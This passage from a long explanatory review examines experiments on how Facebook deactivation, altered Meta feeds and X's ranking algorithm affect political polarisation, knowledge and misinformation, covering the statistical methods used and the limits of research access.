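The effect on affective polarisation looks large or trivial depending on the comparison. The 2020 study cites an estimate that affective polarisation among Americans has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At that rate, the 0.031 SD reduction from five weeks off Facebook would have undone about a year and a half of growth, or about three years at the edge of the interval, but less than 4% of the total rise since 1978. Allcott and colleagues rightly describe the effect as small relative to the long-term trend, but five weeks is also a short time. They can say with more confidence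 that the larger fall in issue polarisation found in 2018 did not reappear. They suggest that a presidential campaign reaches people through so many channels that removing one makes little difference, or that the particular issues in the survey mattered.

### The Trump vote that missed its threshold

The last number in the table is the most contested. The researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1, and anything else, including not voting, as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026. Switching from Trump to Biden lowers a person's score by 2, so the average would fall by the same amount if 13 in every 1,000 participants switched. The researchers estimated that leaving Facebook reduced Trump's share of the two-party vote by 1.16 percentage points, which could decide a close state.

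The confidence interval excludes zero, but the team doesn't count the result as significant because it was running sixteen tests, covering eight outcomes on two platforms. When a true effect is zero, chance still produces a result past the usual 5% threshold about one time in twenty, so if all sixteen true effects had been zero, the team could have expected 0.8 false alarms. It had therefore committed itself to a stricter measure, the q-value, which limits the share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The cut-off was 0.05, and the Trump result had a q-value of 0.076.

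There are still reasons to take the result seriously. About 20% of the control group reported voting differently from how they had said they would in September, so people were still changing their minds. Several related measures, including votes for Republicans in state elections, also shifted away from Trump, but all of these shifts were tiny. Judging by how closely favourability towards Trump goes with voting for him, the small fall in favourability should have lowered the vote score by about 0.008, less than a third of the fall the study found. The true effect, if there is one, seems likely to be smaller than 0.026.

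If Facebook did help Trump, that would not by itself show harm, since his campaign may have used the platform better than Biden's. The three false claims that fewer people believed after leaving Facebook all favored Trump, so the results are consistent with messages on Facebook creating false beliefs that then affected votes. But neither the belief result nor the vote result met the study's threshold for statistical significance, and the study didn't test whether the same people changed both their beliefs and their votes.

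### Other countries, other results

*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the war of the 1990s still divides Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats. The treatment group left Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, when arguments about the war are fiercest. The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements and chose people who followed at least one news or political page and hardly used Twitter or Reddit. They preregistered the prediction that a week off Facebook would make people warmer towards the other ethnic groups.

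People who left instead reported lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed. The effect appeared mostly among those living in areas dominated by one group, perhaps because Facebook was the only place where they regularly came across people from other groups. Once they left, they may have spent the commemoration talking only with their own side. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the surprising result, so it is still a hypothesis. The study was also small. The team managed to email 521 people after the draw, and with two groups of about 260, an effect smaller than roughly 0.17 SD is hard to tell from chance. In *New research on Facebook use in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, Hendrix quotes Andy Guess, a researcher at Princeton, who said the result shows the need to "think hard" about people's offline surroundings and the local context.

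Three members of the team, Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, then ran the same design in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (2023) found that, unlike in Bosnia, leaving Facebook had no detectable effect on attitudes to the other group overall. The link with offline surroundings did reappear, but only among the participants from 2021. Two studies that partly agree are thin support for the idea that the effect depends on offline surroundings, though it is plausible. If it is right, the same platform could divide people in one place and connect them in another.

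Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, repeated the American design during France's presidential election of April 2022. The survey company Ipsos found 2,246 French voters who used Facebook regularly and agreed to enter a lottery. It offered 1,117 of them €80 to stay off Facebook until the day after the second round. People who had left knew less about political news, by 0.07 SD, but no less about sport and entertainment. Their polarisation didn't change, whether measured between parties, between left and right, or in feelings about citizens of North and sub-Saharan African background.

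These are intention-to-treat effects, and many people seem to have broken the rules. Halfway through, only about 38% of those who had simply promised to leave said they hadn't checked their feed at all, compared with almost nobody in the control group. If they were the only ones who left, the effect on them would be 0.07 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.18 SD, close to the American result of 2018. But others had cut down without stopping, and some may have misunderstood the question, so the effect of leaving is probably between 0.07 and 0.18 SD.

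The French team also sent half of the treatment group messages with advice, such as checking information against several sources and staying civil online. Arceneaux and colleagues liken an ordinary deactivation study to paying people to eat fewer calories without telling them what to eat. The advice seemed to improve people's knowledge of politics between the two rounds, but the gain had disappeared by five days after the election.

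Leaving Facebook made no difference to whether French participants believed false headlines. This offers limited reassurance because the headlines were plausible falsehoods in the style of fake news, whereas the American survey used falsehoods that had actually circulated. If participants had never seen a headline on Facebook, leaving the site was unlikely to affect whether they believed it.

In Brazil the main worry is WhatsApp, where false stories spread through private chats. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports an experiment in which participants gave up multimedia content on WhatsApp in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election. They remembered fewer false rumours, so the treatment did reduce their exposure. Yet they were no better at judging which claims were true, and no less polarised, at least over those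 few weeks.

When Arceneaux and colleagues pooled the available Facebook studies, they found that leaving the platform lowered political knowledge by 0.09 SD and raised well-being by 0.05 SD, while the average effect on polarisation was about zero. The finding on knowledge is the most consistent in this literature. The finding on polarisation is harder to interpret, because a real fall in one country and a real rise in another could also average to zero.

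### Twenty-three countries at once

A much larger study may settle whether the effects of using less social media depend on the country. In *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks. They will measure knowledge of the news, exposure to hostility online, attitudes to other groups and well-being, and test whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and strength of democracy.

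*Nature* reviewed the methods and accepted the paper in principle before the main data collection began. It has committed to judging the finished paper by whether the team followed the plan, whatever the results. This removes one common distortion, in which journals publish striking effects but not null results. The team ran pilots on 894 people in three countries but has withheld the results because it wants to ask academics and the public to predict the outcome. Data collection was due to run throughout 2026, and no results had appeared by early December.

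The design has changed since the project was funded. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing the causal impact of social media on polarization around the globe* describes the earlier version, in which participants left only Facebook and the main outcome was affective polarisation. Having people leave social media altogether makes it harder for them to switch platforms, but also harder to tell which platform caused an effect.

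Even this study won't give a precise answer for any one country. If its 8,000 people were spread evenly, each country would have about 350. If half of them cut down, the 95% interval would extend about 0.21 SD either side of the estimate, which is several times the size of the effects on polarisation in the American study. For all 23 countries together, the margin would be about 0.04 SD.

### Who takes the money

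Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users in 2020. Of these, 673,388 clicked on the invitation, and 52,821 consented and were willing to leave. The researchers then excluded people who didn't finish the first survey, whose accounts they couldn't match, or who used Facebook for 15 minutes a day or less. That left 19,857 people, or about one in 530 of those invited. On Instagram, about one in 170 remained. In the earlier 2018 and Bosnian studies, about one in 660 people who saw the advertisements ended up in the draw.

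The lottery makes the two groups similar to each other, but not to other users. The volunteers of 2020 were more liberal than other users and engaged more with civic content. Most of this skew arose when people decided whether to click. The researchers corrected for it by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. This works for traits they had measured, such as party, race and education, but not for how much a person's political life depends on the platform. Somebody who runs a campaign group on Facebook would probably turn down $150 to leave the platform in October.

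The small group who see most of the false stories may have been less likely than other people to volunteer, and changes among them barely move an average anyway. There is one hint that it matters how much people use Facebook. Among those who used it more than the typical participant, access to it lowered belief in the legitimacy of the election, although the average effect across all participants was nil.

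### What fills the time

People who left Facebook moved about a quarter of the time they gained to other social apps and news apps. Phone tracking showed that the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. Those who left spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, and 1 more on news apps. People who left Instagram, where the control group spent 16 minutes a day, moved more than half of that time to other social apps.

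*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same participants, reports that leaving Facebook for the longer period improved mood by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The 2025 working paper behind it reports that all of the time freed from Instagram and most of the time freed from Facebook went to other smartphone apps. The rest of the Facebook time went to things that the phones couldn't record. The 2018 study relied on participants' own accounts of how they spent their time, which made the shift to television and friends look more important.

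If someone replaces angry posts on Facebook with equally angry videos on YouTube, a deactivation study will find no effect, even if both are harmful. But people who left in 2020 didn't look for news elsewhere. They reported getting political information about once a week less than the control group, which averaged 26 times a week, and the drop included television and news sites. So they lost either some of the news that had been reaching them through Facebook or some of the interest that led them to look for more. The Bosnian result, if it holds, may also be an effect of the substitute, because the conversations people had instead may have changed their attitudes.

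### Who answers, and when

In every study, some people don't finish the last survey. If the two groups lose different kinds of people, they become less comparable, even though they were assigned at random. In the Facebook study, 91% of the treatment group and 89% of the control group finished. Even a gap of two percentage points could matter, because the effects are small too.

The researchers checked whether uneven response rates had biased the results. Voting records and platform data exist even for people who stopped answering, and including or excluding those people made a negligible difference. To find the worst case, the researchers evened up the response rates by removing about 2% of the treatment group's answers, first the highest scores and then the lowest. Participation still fell on both platforms, and the Trump vote still fell in the Facebook experiment. Under this test, effects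 as small as those on polarisation could be either positive or negative.

A subtler problem was that the treatment group tended to fill in the November survey earlier than the control group. In those two weeks, as Biden's victory became clear, Republicans were quickly losing faith in the election and Democrats were gaining it. Leaving both platforms at first seemed to have made Republicans more trusting, but the effect disappeared once the researchers compared people who answered on the same day.

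### Knowing about the experiment

Participants always know they are in an experiment, and someone paid to leave Facebook can guess that the researchers suspect it does harm. They may then report feeling calmer or less partisan because that seems to be the right answer. Giving the control group a week off reduced this problem but didn't remove it, because the group paid $150 still knew it had been assigned the longer absence. The French design was more vulnerable to the problem because people in the control group knew they had entered a lottery for €80 and lost.

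Participants' wish to please researchers can't affect voting records, so the null result on turnout is one of the firmest in the field. It can affect survey answers on polarisation, but it would probably have exaggerated the benefits of leaving, and the benefits that researchers found were small. In the Bosnian study, participants who left Facebook reported lower regard for other ethnic groups, a result nobody was hoping for.

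The experiments are clearly more reliable than the surveys they were meant to improve on, at least for effects on mood. In the 2025 working paper, the researchers applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own participants to see whether they would find the same effects. The results were unpredictably wrong, sometimes too favourable to the platforms and sometimes too harsh, so a reader could not have corrected for the error.

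Leaving a platform also changes many things at once. Only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was about politics, and people who leave lose that along with family photographs, local groups and every advertisement. As the two knowledge results show, the losses and gains can cancel out. Five weeks away also may not undo the effects of years of use. To test whether the ranking of posts is to blame, an experimenter has to keep people on the platform and change the ranking.

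## Changing the feed with the platform's help: the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, changed some users' feeds for a research project with outside academics. The deactivation study was part of the same project. In three other experiments, people stayed on the platform but got a different feed for three months. Each change altered what people saw, sometimes for the worse, but none produced a detectable change in political attitudes. How much weight these null results deserve depends on how the company and the academics divided the work, and on what Meta was doing to everyone else's feeds at the time.

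### How the company and the academics divided the work

Facebook (2020) announced the project that August, and said it wanted to know whether social media polarises societies or largely reflects divisions they already have. The academics' press release, in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, says the idea came from researchers inside the company. They approached two professors, Joshua Tucker of New York University and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas, who then picked 15 colleagues. Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* adds that the pair had been recommended by the founders of Social Science One, a body that brokers partnerships between companies and universities. Social Science One had already tried once to get data from the company. Platformer's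 *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that Meta took so long to supply the data that the main backers quit, and that some of what it did supply was accidentally wrong.

The terms on pay, publication and the final say over the text were the same as in the deactivation study. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could read a paper before publication to take out confidential or personal information, but not to approve or reject it. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, handled the link to voting records so that Meta never held them. The team had agreed to stop the experiments before the election if participants' welfare changed much more than expected.

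Meta kept the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch a Meta researcher run an analysis on a shared screen, but they never had individual users' records on their own computers. To get those records, they would have had to become temporary employees of Meta, and they had decided not to work for the company.

### Three changes to the feed

Iyer reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation at the top of their feeds and that 193,880 (1.3%) consented to take part. The altered feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Participants answered two surveys beforehand and three during the experiment, the last two after the election.

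Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one on Facebook and Instagram. The same lead researchers ran a Facebook experiment that removed every reshared post, meaning a post that a friend, Group or Page had passed on rather than written. IDDP's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) summarises that experiment. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, moved posts from friends, Pages and Groups that shared the participant's political leaning lower in the feed.

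The table compares what people saw in Facebook's standard feed and in each altered feed. The percentages are shares of everything in the feed, and a few are calculated by applying a reported rise or fall to the standard feed's figure.

| | Standard feed | Newest first | No reshared posts | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
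| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Political content | 13.5% | about 15.5% | about 11% | Slightly lower |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% | Lower, on a narrower measure |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | Higher | 2.8% |
| Time on Facebook | – | 21% less | 5% less | No clear change |

### Newest posts first

People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than people with the standard feed. The standard-feed group spent 73% more time there each day than the average American who uses Facebook monthly, and the chronological group spent 37% more. Iyer reports that over the three months people with the chronological feed spent about two extra hours on TikTok and more than five extra hours on YouTube.

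Uncivil posts on Facebook nearly halved, as critics of engagement ranking would have predicted. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, which those critics probably would not have expected. People spent less time on the site, but if they scrolled at the same speed as before, they still saw about a third more content from untrustworthy sources in total (1.69 × 0.79 = 1.34). On Instagram, the share from untrustworthy sources rose by 22%, from a base of 1.3%, and uncivil content did not fall.

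Platformer explains the rise by noting that Facebook's algorithm demoted sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, while a feed sorted by time does not. The researchers classed a source as untrustworthy if it had two or more reports against it, so they were judging the algorithm by something close to the list it already used. A falsehood from an account with a clean record would not have counted against either feed.

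Guess and colleagues had predicted that polarisation, political knowledge and participation would all fall. They found no significant change in affective or issue polarisation, knowledge or turnout. For affective polarisation on Facebook, the 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.03 to +0.03 SD. But the experiment changed several things at once. Participants saw less incivility, more untrustworthy content and more posts from moderate friends, and spent less time on the site, so effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

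Iyer lists the team's own reasons for caution. Three months may be too short, and the United States may be unusual. Participants' friends also still had algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm had already ranked the posts those friends chose to share. This is spillover, where one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises a related objection, that ranking may change what people write. If politicians and publishers have learned that angry posts spread further, someone with a chronological feed sees the same angry posts in a different order.

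### No reshared posts

Removing reshares, which are how posts go viral, cut the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. But it cut the share of political news by about 60%, from 6.2% of the feed to 2.5%. Even if all the lost untrustworthy content had been political news, it would have made up only about a fifth of the political news that disappeared. Andrew Guess said in the press release that people lost some potentially misleading posts but also material from trustworthy sources, which is more common among reshares.

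The share of the feed made up of friends' posts fell by 10 percentage points, while the share from Groups rose by 8 and the share from Pages by 2. Participants clicked less on partisan news and reacted less overall, but didn't move to other platforms.

Removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds lowered their knowledge of the news by about 0.07 standard deviations. The researchers were less sure that this effect among participants would hold for all Facebook users. They detected no effect on polarisation, trust in the media, belief in the election's legitimacy or support for political violence. People who left Facebook altogether before the 2020 election also knew less about real news events, so reshares may be one way the site had been informing them.

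### Fewer posts from one's own side

Before changing any feeds, Nyhan and colleagues measured how much like-minded content people normally see. Facebook's software scores each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). The team gave each Page or Group the average score of its audience and called a source liberal at 0.4 or below and conservative at 0.6 or above. They then examined the feeds of all American adults who used Facebook at least monthly, over the three months up to 23 September 2020.

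The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Of the 231 million users, 20.6% got more than three-quarters from their own side, so more than 40 million people were in something like an echo chamber. But these figures classify posts by their source, so a conservative aunt's holiday photographs count as like-minded content for her conservative nephew. Most of what people saw was not political. Political content made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%. Participants in the experiments had about twice as much politics in their feeds, because they used Facebook more than other people and were more political.

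The team randomly assigned half the participants to the treatment group and told nobody which group they were in. For the treatment group, it demoted all content from like-minded sources, not only political content, because it reasoned that an apolitical post can still remind people which side they belong to. It used the strongest demotion that would not leave some users with a nearly empty feed. The analysis covers the 23,377 of 28,296 eligible people who completed at least one survey after the election.

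On a typical day the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The treatment group saw 255, of which 92 were like-minded. A technical fault raised that last number on election day and the day before. The share of posts from like-minded sources was 17.5 percentage points lower in the treatment group. About 7 of those points went to sources on the other side and the rest to sources with no clear leaning, so the treatment increased exposure to neutral sources more than to opposing ones.

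The treatment group resisted the change a little. They were more likely than the control group to comment on or reshare the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to engage with posts from the other side.

The team had registered eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth showed people's votes and opinions of candidates matching their ideology more closely, by 0.056 SD, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect. The team also calculated how large an effect the data could exclude, which studies with null results often don't do. It could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction for all eight outcomes, though a slightly smaller shift would still equal several years of the growth in American affective polarisation. None of 272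 comparisons among subgroups, such as strong partisans or people with especially one-sided feeds, showed a significant effect.

The researchers chose to reduce like-minded posts because increasing them could have done harm, and they acknowledge that showing more of them might polarise people even if showing fewer does not reduce polarisation. The presidential campaign may also have outweighed any effect of the treatment, as it may have in the deactivation study.

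### The emergency measures

Meta was changing the standard feed while the academics were using it as their comparison. It had prepared "break the glass" measures for the election, which are the most likely reason that views of false posts nearly vanished just before the vote. In September 2024 *Science*, which had published the chronological experiment, printed a letter about these measures by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They counted 63 emergency changes to the feed and pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

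The critics used a separate set of Facebook data on links that people had shared at least 100 times, and sorted the links by how the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check judged the outlet. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, says the older ranking returned in March 2021. If the standard feed carried unusually little untrustworthy news during the experiment, a chronological feed would look worse by comparison.

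Little is public about what the 63 changes did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, based on a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. One demoted posts in proportion to the software's estimated probability that they contained hate speech or incitement, and another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud. Others demoted news publishers with low quality scores and users who kept posting claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Facebook withdrew the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and several others in December, then brought them back after 6 January. The rules for the comparison group's feed therefore changed more than once during the three months.

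Untrustworthy content made up 2.6% of the standard feed and 4.4% of the chronological one. As a rough calculation, if the emergency measures cut the standard feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would have been 3.4% without them (2.6 ÷ 0.76), and the chronological feed's share would have been about 28% higher instead of 69% higher. The real correction is probably smaller, because the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November and covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. But election falsehoods were surging in those weeks, so the measures may have removed more than 24% of the untrustworthy content that would otherwise have appeared. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. I think the chronological feed would still have shown more untrustworthy content, but nobody can now tell how much more.

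Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results. According to Jackson, they said they had always described their findings as more nuanced, and the questions as more complex, than Meta suggested. They had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they did not mention that the ranking had changed during the experiment. *Science* editors Thorp and Vinson (2024) wrote an editorial, *Context matters in social media*, to accompany the letter. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, they cautioned that Meta's emergency efforts might have influenced the paper's conclusions. Guess (2024) published a formal correction in *Science* that December.

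The criticism mainly weakens the finding on misinformation. The experiment does not prove that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from falsehoods better than a chronological feed. The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less, because people with the chronological feed did see more untrustworthy content than the control group, whatever the reason, and their attitudes still did not measurably differ. But the measures also targeted hate speech and incitement, so they may have made the standard feed less polarising than usual and reduced any benefit of switching to the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues say only that some of the other results may not replicate.

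The emergency measures are less of a problem for the other two experiments, because Meta's software ranked the feeds of both groups in each experiment and the measures presumably applied to both. Their comparisons hold for the autumn of 2020, but they can't show the effect of removing reshares or like-minded posts from a feed without the emergency measures, which is the feed people had for most of the preceding years.

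### Research by permission

The project's official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, sat in on some 350 meetings and did 41 interviews. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but concluded that nobody should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

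Wagner objected partly to the limits on what the academics could ask for. Some wanted to design new kinds of feed that might reduce polarisation, but Meta let them only switch off or demote what it had already built. Another team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had been evasive or there had been a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

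Wagner also noticed the order of publication. Meta's staff recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told him they expected those papers to show the smallest effects. The order also had an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal. Either way, the first headlines were about null results. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the findings added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Stroud said this was "not the statement we would make". Wagner objected that no serious researcher had ever blamed Facebook alone.

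The safeguards address some of these concerns. Preregistration and the lack of a veto stopped Meta from suppressing unfavorable results, and its executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication. Other researchers can now rerun the analyses on de-identified data held by the University of Michigan's Social Media Archive (*Data from Facebook, Instagram study on 2020 presidential election released*, 2023).

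None of this protects against errors in the data Meta supplied, and Meta did give faulty data to Social Science One. Meta also didn't have to register its own plans. As Bagchi and colleagues point out, the academics had to declare every hypothesis in advance, while the company could change the algorithm under study without telling the public. They say a company could do this to look good, but they don't allege that Meta did.

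### What researchers can get now

Researchers' access has mostly shrunk since 2020. Jackson notes that Meta set up no comparable partnership for the 2024 election. That year the company also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts. *The Demise of CrowdTangle and What It Means for Independent Technology Research* (Tech Policy Press, 2024) discusses the loss. Facebook had not updated the links data behind the emergency-measures letter since 2022. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) used the same source to study how Facebook amplifies news, and its 130,448 links end in that year.

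The main development in the other direction is the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms' duties, which gives researchers two routes to data from the largest ones. The first covers public data, such as posts and their view counts. It works unevenly, as Science Feedback found when most of its requests for random samples failed. The second opened in October 2025 and covers internal data. National regulators vet the researchers, who must be studying what the law calls systemic risks in the EU, including risks to elections.

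In principle, the second route could give researchers some of what Wagner's academics lacked, such as network data or a record of when the ranking changed. But it would not have helped them run their experiments, because it entitles researchers to data without requiring a platform to change anyone's feed.

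## Changing the feed without the platform's help

Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help. The simpler way is to pay people to change something any user can change, such as a feed setting or the list of accounts they follow. Researchers assign the instructions at random, and the platform's own software still builds the feed, so the experiment tests the algorithm that people really use. But researchers can test only the options the platform offers, and they mostly have to take participants' word that they followed the instructions.

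A browser extension, a small program added to a web browser, gives researchers much more control. When someone opens X on a computer, the browser requests a batch of posts from X's servers. The extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them. In some experiments, it also adds or deletes posts. The page then displays the new batch as it would display one from X. The extension in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) handled about 35 posts at a time and added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed. The control group's posts also went through the server but kept their original order, so the delay could not explain any difference between the groups.

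A browser extension misses whatever people see on their phones, and it can only rearrange the posts the platform has sent unless the researchers collect others to insert. Like the Meta experiments, it also leaves the feeds of participants' friends unchanged.

### Opposing opinions and opposing newspapers

Two earlier experiments changed whom people followed. In one, the sociologist Christopher Bail and his colleagues paid Democratic and Republican Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018) reported that Republicans became more conservative after following the liberal account. Democrats who followed the conservative account moved slightly to the left, but that change could have been due to chance.

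In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy invited randomly chosen Facebook users to subscribe to either liberal or conservative news outlets. Subscribing to outlets from the other side did not detectably change people's political opinions, but it reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 SD, or about one degree on the 100-point warmth scale, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets they had subscribed to if those outlets opposed their views, which must have weakened the treatment.

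Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues compared the two experiments and pointed out that Bail's used opinions and Levy's used news outlets. A month of the other side's commentators may well irritate people more than two months of its newspapers. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Bail's concerns policy views and Levy's concerns feelings about the other party. Neither experiment changed how the platform ranked posts.

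### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

In 2023 X offered its users two tabs. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. "For you", the default, reordered those posts, hid some, and added posts from other accounts. Researchers working with Meta had only taken an algorithmic feed away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this and also gave the algorithmic feed to people who had been avoiding it.

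YouGov invited 13,265 members of its American survey panel, and 6,043 of them used X at least several times a month and completed the first survey. Each person was randomly assigned a tab to use until the second survey, and was paid $2.50 for using it and completing that survey. About seven weeks later, in August or September 2023, 4,965 people completed the second survey. About 85% said they had used their assigned tab always or most of the time. Among participants who also ran an extension that recorded which tab they were on, 89% were on their assigned tab.

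Before the study, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The lottery therefore produced four groups:

| | Stayed on chronological | Moved to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
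| Shared Republican policy priorities (score from 0 to 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one ended up further to the right on each political question. They were more hostile to Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, and more likely to give priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. On a score combining all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 SD (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

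For people who had been on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect. The combined score moved 0.02 SD to the right. The interval (calculated from the published p-value) runs from about −0.03 to +0.06, so the data rule out the 0.12 SD leftward shift needed to undo the effect of switching the algorithm on.

Affective polarisation and party loyalty, combined into a single measure, did not change in either case. For people who switched the algorithm on, the estimate was −0.004 SD, and an effect larger than about 0.04 SD in either direction is unlikely. The shift in opinions seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

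### What the algorithm showed people

Whether a rightward shift is harmful depends partly on how the feed produced it. Several hundred participants let the extension save the first 100 posts that X would have shown them under each tab. This gave 268,532 posts for each kind of feed, which a language model labelled by political leaning and type of account.

News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% of those in the algorithmic one. In a person-by-person comparison, their share was 58% lower in the algorithmic feed. Political activists wrote 21.5% of posts in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the algorithmic one, which also had a larger share of entertainment. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, against 2,800 in the chronological one.

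The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in the feed from 14.6% to 17.1% and the share of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. It favoured conservative content, but liberal posts remained nearly twice as common. Some 46% of participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. Such a small change in the balance of posts is unlikely to have moved opinions by itself. The loss of more than half of the news posts was a much bigger change, and the activists' posts that replaced some of them may have been more persuasive.

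The experiment can't show whether Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous autumn and endorsed Trump the following summer, tilted the ranking on purpose. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi interprets the shift as a by-product of ranking by engagement, because the most engaging political posts at that time were conservative. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content years before Musk arrived, which fits Quattrociocchi's interpretation. Whatever the cause, a user of the default tab would not have known about the tilt.

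### Why switching it off might do nothing

The researchers explain the asymmetry by proposing that the algorithm changes whom people follow, and that people keep following those accounts after it is turned off. They were able to examine the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who gave them access. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased their following of conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations but didn't change their following of liberal accounts or news outlets. After the switch, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turned the algorithm off at that point would still see much of what it had introduced.

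If that is right, long-standing users of the algorithmic feed started following such accounts long before the experiment, and changing tabs for seven weeks couldn't undo that. An older study, *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2021), makes the idea more plausible. The researchers set up automated Twitter accounts that behaved identically except that each began by following a different news source. They found no strong or consistent political bias in the feed itself, but what each account later saw depended heavily on its first connections.

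The table also gives this explanation some support. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, 40.9% of the newcomers showed anti-Zelensky sentiment, almost the same as the 41.0% among people who had used that feed all along. The newcomers had also nearly caught up on policy priorities. We would expect this if the algorithm has a lasting effect that appears within a few weeks.

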